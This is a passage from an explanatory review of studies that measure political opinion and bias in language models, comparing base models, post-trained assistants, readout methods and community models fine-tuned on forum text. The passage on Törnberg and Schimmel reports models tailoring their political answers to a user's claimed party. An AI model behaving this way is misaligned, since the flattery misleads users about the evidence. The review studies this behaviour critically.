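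The model's answers were again far more concentrated on one option than people's were. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent. By comparison, 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy.

When the prompt asked how someone from a particular country would answer, the assistant's answers became most similar to that country's overall, but individual answers could still be inaccurate. When answering as a Russian about sex between unmarried adults, the assistant replaced an American-sounding answer with a stereotype of Russians. It called such sex morally unacceptable with a probability of 74 percent and acceptable with a probability of 0.5 percent, whereas about 31 percent of Russians consider it unacceptable and 42 percent consider it acceptable.

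Changing the language of the questions had much less effect. Answers to questions in Russian were still closer to those of Americans and some Europeans than to those of Russians, and asking in Chinese or Turkish did not align the answers with opinion in China or Turkey either. This result and the finding of Waight and colleagues that Chinese questions draw answers more favorable to the Chinese government can both be right, because agreeing with a government about itself is different from agreeing with its citizens about marriage or the economy.

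Durmus and colleagues also found, somewhat to their surprise, that the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions the assistant resembled. The assistant's training text and the human ratings were both mostly in English and mostly American, so the study cannot separate their effects.

Comparing base models with the assistants made from them is a better way to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven such pairs, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. The models read short accounts of conflicts between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military plane, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and the order of the answers so that a habit of choosing "A" would cancel out.

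Most of the base models were close to neutral about China. After post-training, all three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved toward it. The clearest change was in Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its odds of favoring China went from roughly even to about 18 to 1.

The paper's title is stronger than its evidence, though. Chance alone would produce a result like six out of seven fairly often (two-sided *p* = 0.125), and only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China. One supposed base model behaved as if it had already had some post-training, and Mistral's base model assigned almost no probability to either permitted answer. Bladon and Bent also concede that base models may have preferences that this kind of question does not reveal. Waight and colleagues, after all, changed a model's view of China by changing only its training text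 and keeping the post-training the same. A plausible reading of both studies is that the training data contains several views of China and post-training strongly influences which one becomes the default.

### Opinion lean in current models

Recent assistants still lean left on American survey questions when nobody tells them who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) used the Wasserstein distance to compare the answers of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with those of Democrats and Republicans on 1,540 Pew questions. The models were closer to Democrats on 57 to 63 percent of all the questions and on 75 to 82 percent of the 293 that divide the parties most.

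Törnberg and Schimmel then added one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and asked for the model's view. On the 500 most partisan questions, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77 percent to 14–43 percent. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose to 85–93 percent.

Researchers have concluded that the usual tests partly measure sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Raters tend to prefer agreement, so post-training may well encourage sycophancy. When asked to describe who was behind a survey question that didn't identify the asker, the models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic, and 75 percent of the time they said this person wanted to hear the Democratic answer.

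The shift is hard to dispute, but its explanation is less certain. A model could interpret "as a conservative Republican" as a request for a conservative's point of view. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of what the asker wants may have little to do with how it computes its answer. The difference between the two shifts is also partly arithmetic, since a share that starts at 75 percent can fall much further than it can rise.

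In ordinary use, the effect appears to be far smaller. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton had 160 American users ask their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions just before the midterm elections, with memory of past conversations on and off. Memory moved the answers toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. These results are preliminary, and most users had presumably never told ChatGPT their politics as directly as Törnberg and Schimmel's imaginary Republican did.

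Tests of written answers often find a left lean too, but models from different companies differ widely. In June 2026 the Washington Post asked several models more than two dozen political questions and classified the arguments in their answers. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, while Google's Gemini presented both sides more than 90 percent of the time. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 percent of its answers and both sides in the rest. Even Arya, a model that the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles", argued for the left twelve times as often as for the right.

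The Post counted an answer as balanced if it included arguments from both sides. That is hard to do in a short answer, and the models had at most 30 words, according to a summary by the news site AInauten. The limit probably made one-sided answers more common, although Gemini evidently could still give balanced ones.

*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a Swedish study that used a different measure and reached a different result. Researchers compared about 148,000 texts by six models on 107 political issues with the positions of the parties in Sweden's parliament. The models favored no single party and usually ended up near the middle. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the exception, mostly on migration, crime and gender. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which had eight models play roles in political scenarios,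 Grok was also the only one without a significant left lean. Because the studies also used different tasks, they don't show that the models are more neutral in Swedish politics than in American politics. But the middle of one country's party system can be well to the left or right of another's, so a score that is neutral in one country may not be neutral in another.

### The companies' own tests

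OpenAI and Anthropic test their assistants on longer answers instead of survey questions, and each company supplies its own definition of neutrality.

OpenAI, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), objects that multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of everyday use. Its own test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from five political angles. A model grades each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias, for faults such as stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, or amplifying the user's anger. The grading is based on OpenAI's own rulebook for its models. GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower than earlier models. Emotionally charged liberal prompts increased the models' bias more than charged conservative ones did.

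OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. The total includes answers unrelated to politics, such as recipes and computer code, so we can learn very little from the figure about how often the political answers are biased.

Anthropic defines neutrality as equal treatment. Its test gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay supporting a Democratic health policy and one for an essay supporting a Republican policy, and checks whether the model helps equally well with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, which could have biased the results, but GPT-5 agreed with its judgments of even-handedness 92 percent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time.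 A stronger objection is that some models were tested with their system prompts and others, including GPT-5, were not.

These tests measure something different from the surveys, so their results do not contradict each other. A model could write equally good essays for and against gun control, earn a perfect score on Anthropic's test, and still pick the Democratic answer to every multiple-choice question about guns. Anthropic says that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results.

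Some critics do not consider a political lean a fault. Briefly's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias* quotes the researcher Thilo Hagendorff, who says that people who treat left-leaning tendencies as a problem are arguing against alignment itself, the effort to make models helpful, honest and harmless. The Trump administration takes the opposite view and demands "neutral, nonpartisan tools" in an executive order. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicized its neutrality work just as the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". But Brookings, an American think tank, tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted.

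After post-training, a model's answer is poor evidence of the opinions in its corpus and worse evidence of what the public thinks, because different causes can produce the same answer. Suppose an assistant supports a carbon tax in 95 of 100 tries. Perhaps most of the writers in its corpus supported one, or 55 percent of the raters did and training magnified their majority. Or perhaps a company rule required the model to follow expert opinion, or the model assumed the user was an academic. A balanced answer would be no better evidence, since a company can require balance on a question that 90 percent of the public answers the same way.

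### Base models and assistants as simulators

Researchers can ask an assistant for more than its default answer. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two tasks. In emulation, the model answers many times as an individual person, and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the model states directly what percentage of people would choose each option.

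They tested both on three base models and their post-trained counterparts, using 59 Pew questions about the economy. The models had to match the answers of the whole public and of six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. The errors below are average total variation distances, the percentage of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the real one.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
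|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8 | 37.2 | 27.8 | 28.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4 | 42.7 | 22.3 | 18.5 |

The base models were clearly better at emulation, and the post-trained models were mostly a little better at estimation. Post-training made the simulated people too similar, a problem known as variance collapse, but exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size. In the base models, these differences were about 70 percent of their real size.

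Still, the base models' emulation was barely better than giving every option the same percentage, which produces an error of 27.1. The lowest error, 14.2, came from an assistant, Claude Opus 4.6, when it was asked for an estimate. Its base model is not public, so nobody outside Anthropic can compare the two. Assistants evidently keep much of their knowledge about public opinion after post-training, even when their own answers no longer reflect it.

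Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays an assistant who is playing a Republican or a Protestant, and that all the simulated people end up resembling the assistant. They admit that a simpler explanation would also work, which is that post-training narrows a model's outputs whatever role it plays. The formula at the start of this section predicts this narrowing without assuming that an assistant is playing the roles.

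Assistants did better in a larger comparison. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 collections of human answers, from surveys to moral dilemmas. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than giving every option the same percentage. The best assistant scored 40.8 and the best base model 15.9. But Hu and colleagues asked the assistants to state percentages, whereas they took the base models' percentages from token probabilities. The assistants were therefore estimating, which is the task that suits them.

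Post-training improved the predictions on questions where people largely agree but worsened them on questions where people are divided, the ones pollsters usually care about most. Hu and colleagues trace this to two opposing effects of post-training, which makes models better at following instructions but also concentrates their probability on fewer answers.

The effects of post-training also differ between models. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) disabled the refusal mechanism in three assistants simulating Taiwanese voters. Answers became more varied in one model and less varied in the other two. Accuracy fell by six percentage points in one model and hardly changed in another.

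## Ways of reading an opinion out of a model

A readout is the procedure that turns a model's outputs into a numerical measure of an opinion, and changing it can change the apparent opinion. For example, Grief-Albert and colleagues got different results from the same models depending on whether they collected individual answers or asked for percentages.

Suppose a researcher has fine-tuned a model on posts from a cycling forum and wants to know how its members feel about banning cars from city centers. She can check which word the model gives the highest probability in "Banning cars is [blank]". She can have the model write 50 posts about the ban and score their tone, or she can compare the probabilities it gives to "A. Support" and "B. Oppose". She can also ask the model what percentage of members support a ban. These four methods may well give her different answers.

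### Filling in a blank

Some models, such as Google's BERT, learn by predicting missing words in the middle of a sentence, so a researcher can rewrite a survey question as a sentence with a gap. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, did this with questions about the pandemic. In a sentence about closing most businesses to fight the coronavirus, BERT gave the word "necessary" a probability of 0.188. They then fine-tuned copies of BERT on the news from different outlets and computed a score for each answer word *w*:

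score(*w*) = [sum of *P*_tuned(*w*′) over *w* and its synonyms] / *P*_base(*w*).

*P*_tuned is the probability in the fine-tuned model and *P*_base is the probability in the original one.

Dividing a word's probability after fine-tuning by its probability before removes preferences that the model already had. Suppose fine-tuning on one outlet raises "necessary" from 0.188 to 0.235 and "unnecessary" from 0.01 to 0.02. The fine-tuned model still prefers "necessary" by more than ten to one, but most of that preference comes from BERT's original training. The ratios are 1.25 for "necessary" and 2 for "unnecessary", so the outlet's articles shifted the model toward "unnecessary".

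Summing over synonyms accounts for differences in word choice. If an outlet's writers prefer "essential" to "necessary", the model gives "necessary" a lower probability, and a score based on that word alone understates the outlet's support for closures. The correlation between the scores and the survey answers of each outlet's audience was 0.46 with synonyms and 0.19 without them.

As printed, though, the formula adds the probabilities of synonyms only for the fine-tuned model. If the synonyms of "necessary" had a combined probability of 0.094 in the original BERT, a copy with unchanged probabilities would score 0.282/0.188, or 1.5, instead of 1. Words with many synonyms would therefore score too high. Summing over the same words in the denominator would fix this.

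The method also has trouble with degrees of opinion. When a survey question had four answers, from "definitely true" to "not true", Chu and colleagues kept only two opposing words, such as "probably" and "not". They also had to fit a regression to real survey results to turn scores such as 1.25 into percentages of people, so the method needs some human data before it can estimate opinion.

### Generating text and classifying it

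A model that writes freely can express an opinion in its own words, and software can then score the text. Wald and Pfahler wrote six templates, such as "What do you think about XYZ?", and filled them with various words for 15 social groups. This gave 266 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 50 times. In simplified form, the score for a group *d* is

*S*(*d*) = (1/*NX*) Σ Σ sentiment(*g*),

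where *g* is one generated text, *N* is the 50 repetitions and *X* is the number of prompts about the group. Replacing sentiment with toxicity, a measure of abusive language, gives a second score.

When the software fails, it is typically because it reacts to the name of the group, as noted earlier for "rich" and "poor". If it scores "My friends are rich" at +0.5 and "My friends are poor" at −0.5, a program that only repeated its prompt would appear to favor the rich by a full point. Wald and Pfahler's toxicity software rates "gay" as severely toxic, which could explain why texts about homosexual people had the highest average toxicity in every model. Texts about bisexual people had surprisingly positive sentiment scores, possibly because the prompts used "bi", which has other meanings.

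Comparing models removes part of the problem. The gap in sentiment between rich and poor was 0.42 in the original model but only 0.09 in the copy fine-tuned on cryptocurrency forums. The same software scored both, so its negative scoring of the word "poor" can't explain the difference unless one model repeated its prompts more often than the other.

The tone of a text is also a poor measure of its attitude toward the people it mentions. "It's a disgrace that poor people can't afford a dentist" has a negative tone but expresses sympathy for the poor. Conversely, one generated reply insulted the intelligence of women on a stock-trading forum, yet the sentiment software gave it a clearly positive score of 0.649. The toxicity software did flag it, with a score of 0.826 out of 1. Wald and Pfahler suggest also measuring "regard", which is how a text presents the people it mentions, regardless of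 its overall tone.

### Comparing the probabilities of answer options

Santurkar and colleagues used the readout that became standard for survey questions. The prompt lists the possible answers with letters and ends with "Answer:". The researcher looks up the probability of each letter as the next token and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1:

*P*(option *i*) = *P*(letter *i*) / Σ *P*(letter *j*).

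If "A" has a probability of 0.30 and "B" has 0.10, the model's answer is 75 percent A and 25 percent B. The formula leaves out the remaining 0.60, which belongs to tokens that begin some other reply.

Reading the probabilities of the answer letters directly takes much less computation than asking the same question hundreds of times. According to *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), the two methods give closely matching results on multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. We would expect this when the whole answer is one letter, since sampling draws from those same probabilities. The agreement between the methods does not mean that the results of either match people's answers.

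Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, showed that these probabilities often have little to do with the question. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people. To separate a preference for an answer from a preference for its label, they repeated each question with the answers in different orders. A model's "A-bias" on a question with *k* options is

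A-bias = *P*(model picks "A", averaged over all orders) − 1/*k*.

A model that puts 70 percent on "A" whatever the question is would answer yes 70 percent of the time when "yes" comes first, but only 30 percent of the time when "no" does. Its A-bias is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and its answers are evenly split when averaged over both orders.

Every model had a substantial bias toward the option labeled A, and many of the smaller ones chose the same letter nearly every time. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the orders of the answer options, the base models gave every option about the same probability on every question. Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, but nearly all of them answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. The base models split about evenly on both questions.

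Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to a uniform distribution than to the census. Even GPT-4, whose answers came closest to the census, was nearer to it than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

These questions may be a poor test because they are about a person's circumstances, and the prompts did not describe a person. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found a related pattern in the opinion surveys that Santurkar's and Durmus's teams had used. Models seemed most similar to whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. Santurkar and colleagues had found that the base models were closest to moderates, poorer people, Protestants and Catholics, who have the most evenly spread answers among the ideological, income and religious groups in that survey. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models represented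 badly, have the least evenly spread answers among the age and marital status groups.

This makes the original interpretation of the base models hard to defend. A model with no information about Protestants would have produced the same ranking. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add that the shift toward liberal, educated and wealthy groups after post-training could be an artifact of order and label effects. That claim is less certain. Tests of written answers often find that later assistants lean left too, so the evidence for that lean does not come from this readout alone.

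Randomizing the order of the answer options is still worth doing, but it can't reveal an opinion that isn't there. A 50–50 result may mean either that the model has learned that the public is divided or that it has learned nothing about the question.

Some questions also have too many answers for this method. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) deals with choosing a travel destination from 300 airports. Each airport code can take several tokens, so computing one distribution would require 300 to 900 runs of the model. Many companies also reveal the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens.

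### Asking for percentages

The simplest readout is to ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each option. If the stated percentages don't add up to 100, the researcher rescales them:

estimate(*i*) = stated(*i*) / Σ stated(*j*).

A reply of 45, 35 and 30 percent, which adds up to 110, becomes about 41, 32 and 27 percent.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared this with two other readouts. They asked models about the opinions of Democrats, women, people in various countries and other groups, on subjects from politics to which books they would read. The models either stated percentages or wrote a sequence of 30 answers, such as "ABBBA", as if 30 members of the group had replied. For three models, Meister and colleagues could also measure option probabilities. The errors are average total variation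 distances, in percentage points:

| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.9 | 27.8 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.4 | 32.8 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.1 | 31.8 | 45.5 |

Option probabilities were less accurate than giving every option the same percentage, which produces an error of 36.3. This is mainly because the models put nearly all the probability on one or two options. Flattening GPT-4's probabilities with a higher temperature cut its error to 27.3, but doing the same for Llama barely helped. The sequences have some error from sample size alone, since even 30 perfect random draws from the real answers would miss by 11.5 points on average.

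Stated percentages are better, but an error of 23 points is still large. On the American opinion questions and the books, GPT-4's error was 20.4 points, compared with 25.0 for paid workers whom Meister and colleagues recruited to guess other people's opinions. The researchers do not find this encouraging, because people are known to be bad at guessing what the other party thinks, and nobody would base a social survey on such guesses.

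A larger comparison mostly supports the preference for stated percentages. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight readouts using 32 million answers from ten open models. Each prompt described one real survey respondent, and the researchers averaged the predictions over groups such as women or the residents of a state. Stated percentages had the lowest group-level error in three of four surveys. Their error was lower than that of option probabilities by about 22 points for the 2017 German election, 30 points for the 2025 German election and 3 points for the 2016 American election, though the last difference could be chance. Making the model choose one answer worked best for predicting individuals, and having it reason first did not consistently help.

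Newer models still have the problem with individual answers. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on economic games and a personality questionnaire. In distributions built from predictions about individuals, the general-purpose models tended to underestimate how much people differ.

Stated percentages have the opposite fault: they spread opinion more evenly than real people do. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) measured the spread of answers on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (all options are equally common). Real people's answers averaged 0.75, stated percentages 0.85 and option probabilities 0.32.

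Because of this flatness, a model can appear to represent a country's opinions well even when its training data included little about that country. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely each one's survey answers matched the percentages stated by the open model OLMo 3.1. Mongolia came second, although the training data contained virtually no Mongolian text, because Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly across the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had already found this flaw in option probabilities, and it also affects stated percentages, which many researchers now prefer.

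The stated percentages often don't describe what the model itself would do, either. Liu and colleagues asked three models about particular groups. On 37 percent of questions, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the one with the highest option probability. They propose a weighted average of the two readouts, which raised agreement with the model's own top choice from 71.6 to 95.6 percent but also raised the error against real people from 28.8 to 33.8 points. The average therefore makes more sense for studying how simulated people will behave than for estimating public opinion, where the added error makes it a bad choice.

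### Forced choices and free answers

All the multiple-choice methods assume that the model will choose one of the listed answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues examined what happens without that assumption. They reviewed 12 studies that had given language models the political compass test, which Feng and colleagues also used, and found that ten had forced the models to pick an answer.

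Röttger and colleagues first gave the 62 statements to ten models without forcing them to choose an option. Even the most compliant model failed to choose one about a quarter of the time, and neither version of GPT-4 ever did. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, the models stressed in 95 that they could not have an opinion and gave arguments for both sides in 63. The questionnaire has no neutral option, so it can't record such answers.

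The researchers then added increasingly forceful instructions, from "Only answer with the label" to warnings that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but not the ones with these warnings. GPT-4 still gave few or no usable answers. Forcing answers therefore gets results from some models and hardly any from others, depending partly on how the threat is worded.

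Röttger and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 and a small model from Mistral a more natural task, such as writing a blog post about each statement. The prompt still required a clear position. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 usually agreed in the multiple-choice version but usually disagreed in its writing. Mistral's model did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

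Most of the switches on economic questions moved the models to the right, but I am cautious about calling this a change of ideology.

Every switch was toward disagreement, so whether the switches moved left or right politically depends partly on which statements the questionnaire words in a left-wing way. In a hand-checked sample of the written answers, about 79 percent disagreed with the statement.

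Some researchers still defend forced-choice tests. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that fixed choices miss much of what a model might write, but argues that they are useful for large comparisons and cites evidence that models lean the same way across different questionnaires. This evidence supports the direction of a model's lean better than its size, and it can't show what the model will write in a blog post.

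The objection also matters less for silicon sampling. Röttger and colleagues wanted to know which opinions an assistant expresses to its users, who rarely give it a questionnaire. A synthetic respondent stands in for a person who had to choose from a list, so it is reasonable to give the model the same list.

### Checking a readout

A sound readout should give about the same result when the researcher reverses the order of the answers or replaces the option letters with the full text. Ahnert and colleagues measured this with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. For their largest models, it was 0.27 for ordinary option probabilities, 0.60 for stated percentages and 0.74 when the model had to choose one answer. When the model answered freely and then classified its own answers, it was 0.76. The readout with the most accurate group percentages was not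 the most stable.

Paraphrasing the prompt is a harder test. Röttger and colleagues changed only the opening question, for example from "What is your opinion" to "What is your view", and GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of 62 statements. Its position on the political compass moved by up to 1.7 points economically and 2.5 socially between two wordings. Those shifts are larger than the average ones Feng and colleagues got by fine-tuning on partisan text, though the models were different. Written answers were only slightly more stable, with contradictions on 13 statements. The fill-in-the-blank scores held up better when Chu and colleagues used software to reword their prompts, and their correlation with survey answers stayed between 0.41 and 0.50.

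A readout can pass both tests and still be useless, since a model that always answers "yes" is stable. So researchers also need a control item with a known answer. Meister and colleagues told models how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to heads and tails were far from the odds given in the prompt, but their written percentages and sequences of 30 flips were much closer. For sentiment scores, a neutral control could be the bare prompt, or the generated text with the group's name replaced by a placeholder. If the prompt "My friends are poor" scores −0.5 by itself, the researcher knows how much of the result may come from the prompt rather than the model's text.

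When software classifies the answers, a second classifier can reveal errors in the first, as the toxicity score did for the insult that looked positive. But two classifiers may share a fault, such as treating "gay" as an insult, so it is safer to have people label a sample too. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide whether each written answer agreed with its statement, and two of the researchers labeled 200 answers by hand. GPT-4 matched the human labels on 99 percent of the answers from Mistral's model and all of those from GPT-3.5.

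## Training a model on one community's words to study its views

Researchers can recover from a model only what it has learned, and a model trained on the whole web has learned from many groups. To isolate the views of one group, they build a community model, which is trained on that group's words. They hope the model will respond to a new question much as the group would, even if no member ever posted about it.

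### How to build a community model

Take the researcher who wants to know what a cycling forum thinks of banning cars. Her work has five steps:

1. She collects the posts and notes their dates. If she plans to check the model against a survey, she leaves out everything written after the survey began.
2. She decides who belongs to the community. If she counts everyone who posts on the forum, she will include drivers who come to complain about cyclists.
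3. She fine-tunes one copy of a model on the cyclists' posts and another on, say, a motoring forum. Both copies get the same amount of text and the same settings.
4. She gives both copies the same prompts and scores the outputs in the same way.
5. She also gives the prompts to the original model, because any attitude it already showed can't have come from the cyclists.

A researcher should probably start from a base model, since Grief-Albert and colleagues recommend base models for tasks that need generated text. She can also easily train the model for too long. When Wald and Pfahler trained models on their communities' posts for more than two passes, the models tended to ignore the prompt and write about the forum's usual themes.

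### An early attempt in India

Palakodety, KhudaBukhsh and Carbonell used this method to study India's 2019 general election in *Mining Insights from Large-Scale Corpora Using Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2020). They collected 6.2 million comments on Indian news channels' YouTube videos from the 100 days before the result and kept the 1.9 million in English. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT, a model that predicts missing words, on each week's comments. For the blank in "Vote for [blank]", these copies gave the governing party, the BJP, a higher probability than its main rival, Congress, and the BJP won a majority.

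That is a weak test, because there was only one election, the vast majority of exit polls also got it right, and people who comment on YouTube in English are an unusual sample of Indian voters. Deleting every comment that contained the phrase "vote for Modi" gave a more interesting result. The probability of "Modi", the BJP's leader, in the blank fell from 23 to 10 percent, but that of his rival Rahul Gandhi was still only 0.4 percent. The model had evidently learned of Modi's popularity from other comments, whereas a simple count of the deleted phrase would have found nothing.

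The wording around the blank could mislead, though. Both parties' probabilities in "[blank] will win" dropped in the third week, when India and Pakistan were close to war and many commenters were discussing which country would win.

Palakodety and colleagues also had the models fill in the blank in "The biggest problem of India is [blank]". The top answers included terrorism, corruption and unemployment, which were three of the top four problems in a Pew survey from the year before. Terrorism was most prominent in February, the month of a major attack in Kashmir, and later gave way to corruption and unemployment. No survey from those months was available to check the trend.

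To stop prolific commenters from dominating, the researchers repeated the analysis with one random comment per user and got similar results. They acknowledge that this doesn't correct for people who run several accounts. They also found that fine-tuning had slightly damaged the model's general knowledge. When a prompt required somebody's year of birth, the model often gave 1947, the year of India's independence. Some of a community model's odd answers are therefore side effects of the training, unrelated to the community's opinions.

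*Fringe News Networks* (2021) applied the same technique to the United States. It trained a separate BERT on the viewer comments of each news network, then had each model fill in blanks such as "Trump has [blank] the 2020 election".

### Republicans and Democrats on Twitter

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *COMMUNITYLM*, compared community models with a survey of the communities they were meant to represent. They started with about a million active American Twitter users and sorted them by whom they followed. Users counted as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each group's tweets, using 4.7 million per group, all from before the survey began in April 2020. But the lists of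 followed accounts were from February 2022, so anyone who had changed sides in between would be in the wrong group.

The survey, by the American National Election Studies, had asked people to rate 16 public figures and 14 groups from 0 to 100. For each of these 30 items, Jiang and colleagues had both models write 1,000 tweets with openings such as "Joe Biden is the". Software classified each tweet as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1), and the model with the higher average indicated which party felt more warmly toward the item. The researchers compared this with simpler methods:

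| Method | Items correct out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Always answering "Democrats" | 21 |
| Picking the party that mentions the name more often | 16 |
| Finding real tweets by full name and classifying them | 26 |
| Finding real tweets by surname and classifying them | 28 |
| GPT-3 without the tweets, told to write as a Democrat or Republican | 25 to 28 |
| One fine-tuned model per party | 25.4 to 29.2 |
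| One model fine-tuned on both parties' tweets, told which party to write as | 11.4 to 16 |

The ranges cover four ways of wording the prompt, and the fractions are averages over five runs. With the best wording, the community models scored 97.3 percent, the study's headline figure. A surname search scored 93.3 percent, so fine-tuning gained about one item, and that gain depends on picking the best of the four wordings after seeing the results. When the researchers instead classified the tweets with a program based on a list of positive and negative words, the community models and the surname search tied at 28.

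The community models corrected one mistake made by the surname search, which showed Republicans feeling more warmly than Democrats about illegal immigrants. Democrats' ratings were actually 30 points higher. But most of the items were easy, because the parties' average ratings differed by more than 20 points on 19 of the 30 and the test required only the direction of the difference.

Jiang and colleagues also checked how many of the generated tweets were copies. About 65 percent of the Republican model's tweets and 70 percent of the Democratic model's appeared word for word in the training data, ignoring capitalization. They advise other researchers to train for fewer than the ten passes they made through the tweets and to avoid greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable next token. The paper describes greedy decoding in one place and random sampling in another,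 so it is unclear how many of the scored tweets were copies. If most were copies, the method amounts to looking up real tweets and classifying them, much like the surname search, except that nobody knows why the model repeated those tweets rather than others.

Jiang and colleagues suspect that the single model trained on both parties' tweets failed because the two sides' sentiments canceled out. In principle, a model can keep two communities' views separate if the context reveals which one is speaking, as in the earlier example of Senator Vale. But few tweets begin "As a Republican, I think", so the model probably had little chance to learn how such a phrase should change its predictions.

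A party's tweets can differ from its members' opinions. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Republican model's most probable next word was "liar", though at only 3 percent, with "hero" close behind at 2 percent. Yet Republicans in the survey gave Anthony Fauci, the government's leading adviser on the pandemic, an average rating of 58. Of the 16 public figures, they rated only Donald Trump and Mike Pence higher. Andrew Yang, a candidate in the Democratic primaries, did well with both models and ranked first among Democrats in the search of real tweets, but Democrats in the survey put him eleventh. Jiang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the unrepresentative sample of people on Twitter, and Yang's online supporters probably posted much more than the average Democrat.

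EBanks and Jain (2026), in *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government*, present the study's method as one of the most direct ways to measure ideological conflict and propose building similar models for states, metropolitan areas and congressional districts. They don't test the method again, and models for smaller areas would have fewer tweets to learn from.

### Six online communities

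Wald and Pfahler studied prejudice instead of party politics. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on posts and replies from six sources:

- WallStreetBets, a stock-trading forum on Reddit
- several Reddit forums about cryptocurrency
- posts from all over Reddit that mentioned COVID-19
- NoNewNormal, a forum opposed to pandemic restrictions that Reddit later banned
- Ummah, a Muslim forum
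- ChristianChat, a Christian forum

Each source supplied between 1.5 and 2.8 million training examples. The researchers then scored the sentiment of what each model wrote about 15 social groups, using the templates and software described in the previous section.

The forums differ in tone, and people discussing a deadly disease will sound gloomy about everything, so Wald and Pfahler mostly compare groups within one model. The Christian forum's model averaged 0.316 on prompts about Christians and 0.080 on prompts about Muslims, a gap of 0.236. But the original GPT-Neo already had a gap in the same direction. Subtracting it gives the amount that fine-tuning added:

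(0.316 − 0.080) − (0.300 − 0.170) = 0.236 − 0.130 = 0.106.

So more than half of the gap was there before the model had read a single post from the forum. The same subtraction for the other models gives very different results:

| Model | Christians | Muslims | Gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-Neo | 0.300 | 0.170 | 0.130 | |
| ChristianChat | 0.316 | 0.080 | 0.236 | +0.106 |
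| NoNewNormal | 0.119 | −0.018 | 0.137 | +0.007 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.196 | 0.158 | 0.038 | −0.092 |
| Ummah | 0.174 | 0.143 | 0.031 | −0.099 |
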